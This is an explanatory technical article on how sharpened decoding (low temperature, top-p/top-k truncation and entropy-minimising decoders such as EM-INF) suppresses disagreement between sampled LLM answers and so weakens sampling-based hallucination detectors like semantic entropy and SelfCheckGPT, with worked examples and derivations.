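# How sharpened decoding weakens uncertainty estimates based on repeated sampling

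## What are sampling-based uncertainty estimates, and what is sharpened decoding?

Large language models sometimes give wrong answers that are often worded no differently from right ones. Sampling-based uncertainty estimates are meant to catch such errors without a reference answer. These methods sample several answers to the same question, measure how much the answers disagree, and treat disagreement as a warning. Sharpened decoding means generating text with settings, many of them routine, that shift probability towards the words or answers that were already most likely. This interferes with the measurement because it makes repeated answers agree even when they are wrong.

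*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. The right answer is a mutant protein, KRAS G12C, but a model given identical instructions may sometimes answer G12C and sometimes G12D. Suppose someone asks ten times at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and gets G12D six times, G12C three times and G12V once (these counts are invented for illustration). A detector that compares the ten answers would find three incompatible claims and flag the question. At temperature 0.1, the same model would very probably answer the same question with G12D all ten times. The detector would then find no disagreement and fail to flag the wrong answer.

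### From logits to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, a decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the softmax with temperature, which in slightly simplified notation is

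$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Dividing by a number below 1 widens the gaps between logits, so the likeliest tokens gain at the expense of the rest. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At $T = 0.5$ they are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and at $T = 0.1$ the top token has more than 0.9999. The token entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures the spread of such a distribution in nats. It falls from 0.83 at $T = 1$ to 0.44 at $T = 0.5$, and it would reach zero if one token had all the probability. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, is the limit as the temperature goes to zero.

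Truncation also sharpens the distribution, by removing unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With $p = 0.9$, only the two most likely of the three tokens above remain, because their probabilities, 0.665 and 0.245, add up to 0.910. Rescaling raises these to 0.731 and 0.269, and the third token can no longer appear, however many samples we draw.

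People sharpen decoding to improve the quality of the generated text. Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced top-p sampling, found that text sampled from GPT-2's unmodified distribution drifted into incoherence. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together probable enough that the decoder picks one fairly often. Searching for the most probable continuation instead produced text that repeated itself in loops. They noted from earlier work that lowering the temperature improves quality but reduces diversity, a tradeoff most users would gladly accept for a single factual answer. Entropy-minimising decoders, a more aggressive group of methods, adjust the logits or select among continuations specifically to lower the model's measured uncertainty.

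### The estimators

A method that estimates uncertainty from repeated answers needs a rule for when two answers agree. Exact matching would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers to a question about the capital of France, even though they mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed a rule based on mutual entailment, under which two answers share a meaning if each follows from the other, given the question. The procedure compares each sampled answer in turn with one member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if it and that member entail each other, and starts a new group if there is no match. These groups are called semantic clusters.

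Another model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used a fairly small classifier and checked it against 300 hand-labelled generations. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage. Clustering still involves mistakes and judgement calls. In one case, Farquhar and colleagues report that "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in separate clusters, so the method measured uncertainty where a reader would probably see none.

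Semantic entropy is the entropy of the answers over these clusters. In the version of Farquhar and colleagues, each cluster $C_i$ gets the summed probability of the sampled answers in it, as a share of the total over all $M$ samples:

$$P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s)}{\sum_{\text{all } s} P(s)}, \qquad SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\ln P(C_i)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in answer $s$. The plain product would penalise long answers merely for being long, though Farquhar and colleagues concede that this correction has little theoretical justification. An example from Kuhn and colleagues shows what the clustering contributes. If a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, a word-level entropy is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy drops to 0.33. (The 2023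 paper then estimated the quantity from samples with an unweighted average of negative log-probabilities over clusters, so its values are not on the same scale as the later ones.)

Many commercial systems return text without probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues replace $P(C_i)$ with $n_i/M$, the number of answers in the cluster divided by the number of samples. They call this discrete semantic entropy and found that it performs about as well. However, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) documents that it usually underestimates entropy at practical sample sizes. This is partly because small samples can miss less likely meanings. For example, a meaning with a true probability of 10% is absent from ten samples about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

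An even simpler uncertainty estimate is the number of clusters. Kuhn and colleagues tried it as a score on its own, and *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) used it as a baseline for models that return only text.

The agreement rate has a different origin. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, wanted better answers to reasoning problems. They sampled up to 40 worked solutions per problem, discarded the working, and took a majority vote over the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_M$:

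$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

The vote $\hat{a}$ raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. The same samples also give the agreement rate $A$, which Wang and colleagues found to be highly correlated with accuracy. They suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. They sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, usually with top-k truncation as well, so the original agreement rates already came from sharpened distributions. A recent handbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical temperature range.

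SelfCheckGPT, from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, starts from one particular response and asks how well other samples support it. Manakul and colleagues generated the response to be checked at temperature 0 and then drew 20 further samples at temperature 1. For each sentence $r$ of the response, one variant averages the probability, according to an entailment classifier, that sample $S^n$ contradicts it:

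$$S_{\text{NLI}}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r, S^n)$$

Another variant uses a language model to check whether each sample supports the sentence, scores yes as 0, no as 1 and any other answer as 0.5, and averages the scores. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) still compares a base response at temperature 0 with samples drawn at a high temperature, and *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the comparison to single facts instead of whole sentences.

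### One set of answers, four scores

Return to the ten answers about Sotorasib, split 6, 3 and 1. The frequency-based entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.898 \text{ nats.}$$

The probability-based version also uses the length-normalised probability of each answer. Suppose this is 0.5 for each of the six G12D answers, 0.3 for each of the three G12C answers and 0.1 for the single G12V answer. The cluster sums are then 3.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the shares are 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025, and the entropy is 0.644 nats. The table compares these values with the scores for ten answers that all mean the same thing.

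| Score | Answers split 6, 3, 1 | All ten alike |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, from probabilities | 0.644 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy, from frequencies | 0.898 | 0 |
| Number of semantic clusters | 3 | 1 |
| Agreement rate | 0.6 | 1.0 |

When there is only one cluster (right-hand column), every score takes the value that indicates the most certainty. Using token probabilities does not change this, because a single cluster has a share of 1 whatever the probabilities of its members.

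Unlike entropy, the SelfCheckGPT score depends on which answer the user was shown. With a yes-or-no check that makes no mistakes, the response "G12D" scores 0.4, because four of the ten samples fail to support it, while "G12C" scores 0.7. Lin and colleagues use "uncertainty" for a property of the question and "confidence" for a property of the question together with one specific answer.

### Flagging, abstaining and grading the detector

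A developer turns a score into a decision by picking a threshold. When the score is above it, the system can attach a warning, check an outside source, or decline to answer. Answering only when estimated uncertainty is below the threshold is called selective answering, and this is where the scores affect what people are told. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* presents semantic entropy as a safety gate that can readily be used in clinical workflows.

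Testing a detector requires questions with known answers. For each question, Farquhar and colleagues generated one answer at temperature 0.1 and graded it for correctness. They also drew ten measurement samples, which are extra answers used only to estimate uncertainty, at temperature 1. Top-p truncation at 0.9 and top-k truncation at 50 lightly sharpened these samples.

Researchers usually evaluate uncertainty scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.898 and 0, and two right answers score 0.325 (a nine-to-one split) and 0, there are four possible pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in two, ties in one and scores lower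 in one, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625. If all four scores were zero, it would be 0.5. Across the 30 combinations of model and task that Farquhar and colleagues tested, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, and an entropy that ignores meaning averaged 0.691.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers. A developer whose system will abstain on some questions also wants to know how accurate it is on the ones it answers. Lin and colleagues plot this accuracy against the share of questions rejected. In one of their examples, a LLaMA model's accuracy on TriviaQA rises from 62% to around 90% when only the half of the questions with the lowest uncertainty is kept. The area under such a curve summarises accuracy over all rejection thresholds. That area also depends on the model's accuracy before any questions are rejected, so a change of temperature that improves the answers can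 raise the area even if the score ranks them no better.

### The assumption they share

All of these methods treat variation between samples as a sign of the model's uncertainty, and uncertainty as a sign of error. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) named and tested this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. In the version they find most useful, a correct answer resembles the other samples for the same question more than an incorrect answer does. They compared the average similarities of correct and incorrect answers on eight datasets, covering question answering, summarisation and the translation of questions into database queries. The pattern was widespread, though its strength varied with the setting. Kuhn and colleagues also found more variation when the model was wrong, with ten samples on TriviaQA containing an average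 of 3.89 distinct meanings, compared with 1.89 when it answered correctly.

The assumption can fail when training has left a model with a firm misconception, because its samples will agree on the error at any ordinary temperature. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that consistency can stay high when the model is confidently wrong.

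Sampling-based estimates can also fail because of the decoder, even when the model's own probabilities are spread over several answers. Samples follow the model's distribution exactly only at temperature 1 with no truncation. Other settings reshape that distribution, and sharpening makes the samples vary less without adding anything to what the model has learned. Lin and colleagues note that greedy decoding gives degenerate results for all methods of this type, since every sample is the same. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) states that methods that query a model repeatedly rely on a non-zero temperature to produce the diversity they measure. An entropy of 0.3 nats at temperature 0.5 is therefore not comparable to 0.3 nats at temperature 1.

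## Why do repeated answers stop disagreeing when the temperature falls?

The arithmetic is simplest if a whole answer counts as one draw from a fixed list, as when a model picks an option in a multiple-choice test. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ at temperature 1. Dividing the logits by $T$ amounts to raising each probability to the power $b = 1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

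$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\,b}}{Z(b)}, \qquad Z(b) = \sum_j p_j^{\,b}$$

An answer that is twice as likely as another at $T = 1$ is four times as likely at $T = 0.5$, where $b = 2$, and 1,024 times as likely at $T = 0.1$.

Suppose the model's own probabilities for the Sotorasib question are 0.6 for G12D, 0.3 for G12C and 0.1 for G12V. If the ten samples are independent, the chance that they all agree is $\sum_i q_i^{10}$.

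| Temperature | Probabilities of the three answers | Entropy (nats) | Chance that all ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.898 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 0.594 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.970, 0.030, 0.0001 | 0.137 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, under 0.0001 | 0.008 | 99% |

The most likely answer here, G12D, is wrong, so sharpening makes the samples less accurate as well as more uniform. The chance that a sample gives the right answer, G12C, falls from 30% at $T = 1$ to 0.1% at $T = 0.1$. The samples would look the same if G12D were right, but accuracy would rise from 60% to 99.9%.

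### Why the entropy of a single draw cannot rise

The entropy in the table falls at every step, and this holds for any list of answers. The proof starts from $Z(b)$, the sum used for rescaling. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, recall a standard result from statistical physics, that the first two derivatives of its logarithm are a mean and a variance. In terms of log-probabilities, with both taken under the sharpened distribution $q$,

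$$\frac{d \ln Z}{db} = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p], \qquad \frac{d^2 \ln Z}{db^2} = \mathrm{Var}_q(\ln p)$$

Since $\ln q_i = b \ln p_i - \ln Z$, the entropy of $q$ is

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i = \ln Z - b\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p]$$

Differentiating this produces the mean twice with opposite signs. The two cancel, which leaves the result that *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) derives for logits:

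$$\frac{dH}{db} = -b\,\mathrm{Var}_q(\ln p)$$

A variance is never negative, so the entropy cannot rise as $b$ grows and the temperature falls. For the three answers above, the variance at $T = 1$ is 0.315, so the entropy initially falls at a rate of 0.315 nats per unit of $b$ as the temperature drops below 1.

The variance is zero only when all possible answers are equally likely. A model split exactly 50/50 between two answers stays split that way at every temperature above zero. Sharpening therefore has little effect on near-ties but a large effect when one answer has a clear but modest lead, as G12D does.

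### What truncation removes for good

Lowering the temperature makes the less likely answers rare, but in principle enough samples would still include them. Truncation can remove them entirely. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps G12D and G12C, whose probabilities already add up to 0.9, and drops G12V, so no number of samples would include it. Without truncation, a hundred samples at $T = 1$ would almost certainly include G12V.

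The two settings also reinforce each other. If the decoder applies the temperature first, G12D's probability alone exceeds the 0.9 cutoff once $T$ drops below about 0.31. G12D is then the only answer left to sample, so at $T = 0.2$ the chance of ten identical samples is 100% instead of 73%.

When an answer has several tokens, the decoder truncates at every step, so the answer disappears if any one of its tokens falls outside the permitted set at its position, however likely the others are. The log-probabilities may still contain a trace of it. Moslonka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that common inference software, including OpenAI's API, typically returns log-probabilities computed from the raw logits, whatever temperature the user has set. A method that only compares sampled texts does not use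 these log-probabilities.

### Ties at zero

Lower entropy does not necessarily hurt error detection. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if sharpening lowered every question's entropy but kept the questions in the same order.

The problem comes from estimating entropy with few samples. Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly, giving probability 0.95 to the right answer and 0.05 to one wrong answer. It answers the other half incorrectly, with the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 split from before. A simple detector draws ten samples and flags a question if any of them disagree. If $w$ is the share of incorrectly answered questions that it flags and $r$ is the share of correctly answered questions that it flags, its AUROC is $(1 + w - r)/2$. The last column gives the AUROC when the same samples are scored by frequency-based semantic entropy instead.

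| Temperature | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC, any disagreement | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 40.1% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 2.7% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 26.6% | under 0.01% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | under 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At $T = 0.1$, the samples for nearly every question form a single cluster with one shared meaning, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the estimated entropy is exactly zero. Because almost every pair of questions is tied on entropy, the detector does no better than guessing.

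The rise from 0.80 to 0.94 at $T = 0.5$ depends on the yes-or-no reading of the samples. At $T = 1$, the detector flags 40% of the right answers because of one or two stray samples. Moderate sharpening removes most of these false alarms, while the wrong answers still show disagreement. Semantic entropy already scores a nine-to-one split lower than a six-three-one split, so it has less to gain from sharpening, and its AUROC falls slightly. However, $T = 1$ is not always the best setting for entropy, since Kuhn and colleagues measured their highest AUROC on TriviaQA at 0.5. The example shows why the score fails at low temperatures, but it includes only two kinds of question, so it cannot establish the best temperature in practice.

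With unlimited samples, the detector would still work at $T = 0.1$. The exact entropy would be 0.008 nats for each question the model answers wrongly and less than $10^{-11}$ for each one it answers correctly, so the ranking would be perfect. But at that temperature, it takes about 710 samples to have a 50% chance of seeing two different answers to a question the model gets wrong. It takes 23 samples at $T = 0.2$ and three at $T = 0.5$.

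Drawing more samples does not always recover the ranking of questions by entropy at $T = 1$, because lowering the temperature reduces entropy far more for some questions than for others. For example, one question might have two equally likely answers, while another has a leading answer with probability 0.6 and four others with 0.1 each. At $T = 1$ the second question has the higher entropy, at 1.23 nats against 0.69. Its entropy falls to 0.46 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.005 at $T = 0.2$, while the evenly split question stays at 0.69. The exact entropies are then in the opposite order, so using more samples to estimate them more accurately would not restore the original ranking.

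Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, call this uneven effect dose mismatch. They show that for $b$ close to 1 the distance between the sharpened and the original distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately

$$\frac{(b-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\ln p)$$

The same kind of variance governs the fall in entropy. It differed widely across the reasoning problems studied, so the same setting barely changed some distributions and nearly collapsed others.

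### The likeliest wording and the likeliest meaning

So far each answer has had only one wording, but in free text a meaning can usually be worded in several ways, and sharpening acts on the probability of each wording. Suppose a model can express the right answer in three wordings with a probability of 0.2 each, and a wrong answer in a single wording with a probability of 0.4. At $T = 1$ the right meaning leads by 60% to 40%. But the wrong answer has the most likely single wording, so sharpening increases its share. At $T = 0.5$ the right meaning has a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$ against $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the wrong one, and the right meaning's share falls to 43%.

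| Temperature | Share of the right meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) | Chance that ten samples share one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.683 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 0.293 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.020 | 97% |

As the temperature falls, semantic entropy rises slightly before it falls, because the two meanings become equally likely at $T \approx 0.63$. The derivative above applies to the entropy of the individual wordings, which falls throughout, from 1.33 nats to 1.15 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.39 at $T = 0.2$. Semantic entropy leaves out the variation among wordings with the same meaning, so it can rise even while the entropy of the wordings falls.

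Lowering the temperature to $T = 0.5$ is fairly harmless for a detector, because the samples disagree about as much as before and the question still gets flagged. However, the majority answer has already changed from right to wrong. At $T = 0.2$, all ten samples have a 41% chance of sharing one meaning, and if they do, that meaning is almost certainly wrong.

Experiments by Yang, Sun and Ma are the closest published parallel. They studied power sampling, a family of methods that sharpen the distribution over whole answers by raising the probability of each complete text to a power. For each of several thousand problem-and-model pairs, they drew eight worked solutions at temperature 1 with top-k truncation at 50. They compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote weighted to imitate sharpening with an exponent of 4. On mathematics and physics problems, the weighted vote did worse for all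 three models tested. The largest drop was on a set of olympiad problems, where the accuracy of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. On programming tasks, two of the three models did better with the weighted vote.

In one representative setting, sharpening raised the average probability on correct solutions from 0.433 to 0.464, but the strongest wrong answer gained more, so the correct answer's average margin over it fell from 0.132 to −0.072. Yang and colleagues give much the same explanation as the example above, in which several moderately likely lines of reasoning that reach the right answer are outweighed by one very likely line that reaches a wrong one. They measured accuracy, not uncertainty, and reweighted existing samples instead of drawing new ones. With only eight long solutions and an exponent of 4, one solution can easily outweigh the rest, so the size of the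 losses may partly reflect the small pool. In a separate check on 1,118 questions, however, reweighting and actual repeated power sampling chose the same answer 99.55% of the time.

A related problem arises when a question has several correct answers that differ in meaning. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) group generated programs by what they do when run. They note that on programming tasks that accept more than one output, a vote can favour a single dominant error even when the correct programs together have more probability. Clustering by meaning does not help, because the correct programs behave differently from one another. Sharpening would probably widen the dominant error's lead.

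In another of their examples, GPT-4o had a 0.07 probability of writing a correct program for a task and a 0.23 probability of making its most common error, a ratio of about 3 to 1 in favour of the error. If each behaviour corresponded to one text, the ratio would be about 11 to 1 at $T = 0.5$ and 383 to 1 at $T = 0.2$.

### Token by token

Ordinary decoders do not sharpen whole answers. They apply the temperature to each next-token distribution in turn and rescale at every step. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two procedures are equivalent. The difference is visible in a formula from *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026). If $x_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $x_{<t}$ the text before it, token-by-token temperature gives the complete text $x$ the probability

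$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)^b}{\prod_t Z_t(x_{<t})}, \qquad Z_t(x_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})^b$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Whole-sequence sharpening would divide $p(x)^b$ by the same constant for every text. Here the divisor depends on the path taken, and texts that pass through different prefixes get different corrections.

This can reverse the result of the wording example. Suppose the three right wordings and the wrong one all begin with different tokens, and the first token determines the rest of the answer. The decoder then chooses between first tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the right meaning's share falls to 43% at $T = 0.5$ and 9% at $T = 0.2$, as in the table. Now suppose instead that the three right wordings all begin with "The", which has a probability of 0.6, and then branch into three equally likely continuations. The wrong answer begins with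 "It", which has a probability of 0.4. The complete answers have the same probabilities as before, but sharpening now favours "The" at the first step, so the right meaning's share rises to 69% at $T = 0.5$ and 88% at $T = 0.2$.

Karan and Du describe the general pattern. Low-temperature sampling favours tokens that lead to many continuations, even if each of these is unlikely, while whole-sequence sharpening favours tokens that lead to a few likely ones. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact gap. For two candidate next tokens $u$ and $v$, the odds of $u$ against $v$ under whole-sequence sharpening equal the odds under token-by-token temperature multiplied by

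$$\exp\big((1-b)\,[H_b(u) - H_b(v)]\big)$$

where $H_b(u)$ is the Rényi entropy of order $b$ of everything that could follow $u$. Rényi entropy is a variant of the usual entropy, and like it is zero when there is only one possible continuation and $\ln k$ when there are $k$ equally likely ones. In the example the values are $\ln 3$ after "The" and 0 after "It". At $b = 2$ the factor is therefore 1/3. Token-by-token temperature gives odds of 2.25 to 1 for "The", and whole-sequence sharpening gives 0.75 to 1.

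The two procedures are equivalent when only one token is in doubt. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that they are identical on the last token of a text, so a one-token answer, such as "yes" or a multiple-choice letter, behaves exactly like the single draw at the start of this section. The Sotorasib figures also hold if the model is sure of everything except the final letter of the mutation.

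The rule that entropy falls with temperature can fail for longer answers. Mattei and Loureiro prove the rule for a single choice among classes, but they dispute the common claim that a higher temperature makes the output of language models more diverse. For example, suppose one first token, with a probability of 0.6, leads to ten equally likely continuations, and another, with a probability of 0.4, leads to just one. The entropy of the complete answer is 2.05 nats at $T = 1$. Lowering the temperature makes the decoder choose the first of these tokens more often, but leaves its ten continuations equally likely. The entropy therefore rises to 2.21 nats at $T = 0.5$ and 2.39 at $T = 0.2$. The effect is so clear here because the continuations are exactly tied, which is artificial.

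Long answers can also keep varying simply because they contain many choices. At $T = 0.2$, a model choosing between tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 samples the most likely one 97% of the time. Over 50 such steps, it samples the most likely token every time in only 21% of answers. Answers vary even more when the probabilities are closer. With two tokens at 0.52 and 0.48, the split is still 69 to 31 at $T = 0.1$. Once two samples diverge, the model is continuing from different texts, so the later probabilities may also differ.

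Variation in wording is weak evidence about any particular fact. A paragraph on Sotorasib sampled at $T = 0.2$ might be worded differently every time and still name G12D as the mutation in 97% of samples, as long as the earlier wording does not change the probability of that answer. A reader who glanced at ten such paragraphs would see varied wording, but a detector that compared their claims would probably find no disagreement about the mutation.

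### What estimators of unseen meanings can and cannot correct

Part of the problem is that a sample of answers can miss some of the meanings the model could produce. Ecologists who count species in a sample of animals have probably missed some too, and they have methods for estimating how many. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* applies these methods to the meanings of sampled answers.

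Even without sharpening, ten samples may be too few to include every meaning. In the paper's example, the meanings of a model's answers follow Zipf's law, so the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With five or more meanings, the rarest is expected to appear less than once in ten samples. Sharpening lowers this threshold to three meanings at $T = 0.5$ and two at $T = 0.2$.

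The standard correction, known as Good–Turing, uses singletons, which are clusters that contain exactly one sample. Many singletons suggest that further sampling would turn up new meanings. If $k$ is the number of clusters observed in $n$ samples and $f_1$ the number of singletons, the estimated total number of meanings is

$$\hat{S} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

If ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, there is one singleton, and the estimated number of meanings is $30/9$, or about 3.3, instead of the 3 observed. The Chao–Shen estimator uses the same idea to correct the entropy. It scales down the observed frequencies to make room for unseen meanings, and gives more weight to clusters that a sample of that size could easily have missed. For the 6, 3, 1 split, it raises the entropy from 0.898 to 1.06 nats. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sample matches them exactly, so 0.898 is the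 true entropy and the corrected value is too high. The correction is useful on average because most small samples underestimate the entropy.

The paper combines Good–Turing with a softer count of meanings, based on how strongly a classifier judges each pair of answers to entail one another. It tested the estimators on samples drawn at temperature 1, with five models and four question sets. In every case, the combined estimator's errors from ten samples, measured against a reference entropy computed from 100, were smaller than those of the uncorrected frequencies or the Chao–Shen formula. For Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69. At detecting wrong answers, the combined count of meanings likely ranked between first and fourth among eleven methods, while uncorrected semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. The correction sometimes overestimated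 the entropy. On three questions, a very rare meaning appeared among the first ten samples, and the estimate was about ten times too high.

These are good results for samples that already disagree somewhat. When all ten answers fall in one cluster, there are no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate is $10/10 = 1$ meaning and the Chao–Shen entropy is zero. The softer count can rise slightly above 1 if the answers are paraphrases that the classifier does not treat as fully equivalent, which might break some ties. But this reflects differences in wording more than an unseen meaning, and at low temperatures short answers tend to be identical word for word. The corrections therefore help least on the questions where sharpening has hidden the disagreement.

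Even a perfect estimator would face a further limit, because these methods estimate the entropy of the distribution that produced the samples. At $T = 0.1$ the correct value for the Sotorasib question is 0.008 nats. An estimator that returned 0.898 would be wrong about the sharpened distribution, even if that number would be useful to the person asking. For a single draw, one could in principle undo the sharpening by raising the estimated probabilities to the power $T$ and rescaling. This requires estimating the second answer's probability, which is about one in a thousand at $T = 0.1$, too small to estimate from ten samples.

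If other meanings together had more than 26% of the probability, ten samples would all have the main meaning less than 5% of the time. At $T = 1$, ten matching samples are therefore reasonable evidence that the alternatives have at most about a quarter of the model's probability. At $T = 0.2$, the same 26% confidence limit applies to the sharpened distribution. For a question with two possible answers, a second answer with 26% after sharpening had 45% before it, so ten matching samples are compatible with a model that is almost evenly divided.

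## What do entropy-minimising decoders do to disagreement between samples?

A fixed temperature divides the logits by the same number at every step, however uncertain the model is. Entropy-minimising decoders instead measure uncertainty during generation and adjust the next token, or the next stretch of reasoning, to reduce it. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the simplest example, EM-INF, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. EM-INF lowers the token entropy at each uncertain step without changing the model's parameters. They reason that a fairly capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident, so pushing it towards its confident outputs should improve the answers.

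### How EM-INF changes the logits

The model first computes its logits as usual. EM-INF then treats these numbers as free parameters and runs gradient descent on them to minimise

$$\max\big(H(z),\, \delta\big)$$

where $H(z)$ is the token entropy and $\delta$ is a floor. Five to fifteen gradient steps are enough, and floors between 0.1 and 0.5 worked best. Once the entropy is at or below the floor, the gradient is zero and the logits stop moving. The decoder then samples a token from the adjusted distribution. Without the floor, the procedure would in effect turn into greedy decoding.

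The direction of each update follows from the derivative of the softmax, $\partial p_i/\partial z_j = p_i(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j)$. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -p_j(\ln p_j + H)$$

so a descent step of size $\eta$ is

$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\, p_j(\ln p_j + H)$$

The bracket is positive when $p_j$ is above $e^{-H}$, so the logits of those tokens rise and the others fall. If $k$ tokens are equally likely, $e^{-H}$ is $1/k$ and the logits don't change.

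Very unlikely tokens barely move either, because the update is multiplied by their small probability. Differentiating $p(\ln p + H)$ shows that the strongest downward push is at $p = e^{-(H+1)}$. For the Sotorasib split of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.898, so the dividing line is at 0.407 and the strongest downward push is at 0.150.

| Token | Probability | Change in logit per unit of step size |
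|---|---|---|
| G12D (wrong) | 0.6 | +0.232 |
| G12C (right) | 0.3 | −0.092 |
| G12V (wrong) | 0.1 | −0.140 |

A fourth token with probability 0.001 would get a push of only about −0.006. EM-INF therefore acts mainly on the plausible alternatives, the answers that would have shown up as disagreement between samples.

With a step size of 1, chosen here for illustration, the three probabilities become 0.677, 0.245 and 0.078 after one step. After four steps they are 0.893, 0.078 and 0.029, and after twelve they are 0.983, 0.011 and 0.006, with an entropy of 0.099. G12V is still about half as likely as G12C then. A fixed temperature with the same entropy would make G12V several hundred times rarer than G12C, because lowering the temperature widens all gaps between log-probabilities in proportion. This difference hardly affects a detector, because nearly every sample is G12D in both cases.

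### What the floor leaves

Suppose the answer depends on a choice between two tokens. If EM-INF lowers the entropy of that choice to a floor of 0.1, the less likely token has a probability of about 2%, and ten samples all agree about 81% of the time. With a floor of 0.5, that token has a probability of about 20%, and ten samples all agree only 11% of the time. The floors that worked best ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so two users following the same advice could see very different amounts of disagreement.

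An answer can also depend on several forks. With five independent forks, each with an entropy of 0.1, all ten samples would match at every fork only about a third of the time. The single-fork figures therefore describe short factual answers better than long derivations.

Agarwal and colleagues compared EM-INF with a simpler method, adaptive temperature. At each step it searches for the highest temperature that brings the entropy down to

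$$\max(\alpha H,\, \delta)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6 in the best settings. If the entropy is already below the floor, the temperature stays at 1. For the Sotorasib split, halving the entropy takes a temperature of about 0.38. The chance that ten samples all agree rises from 0.6% to 20%.

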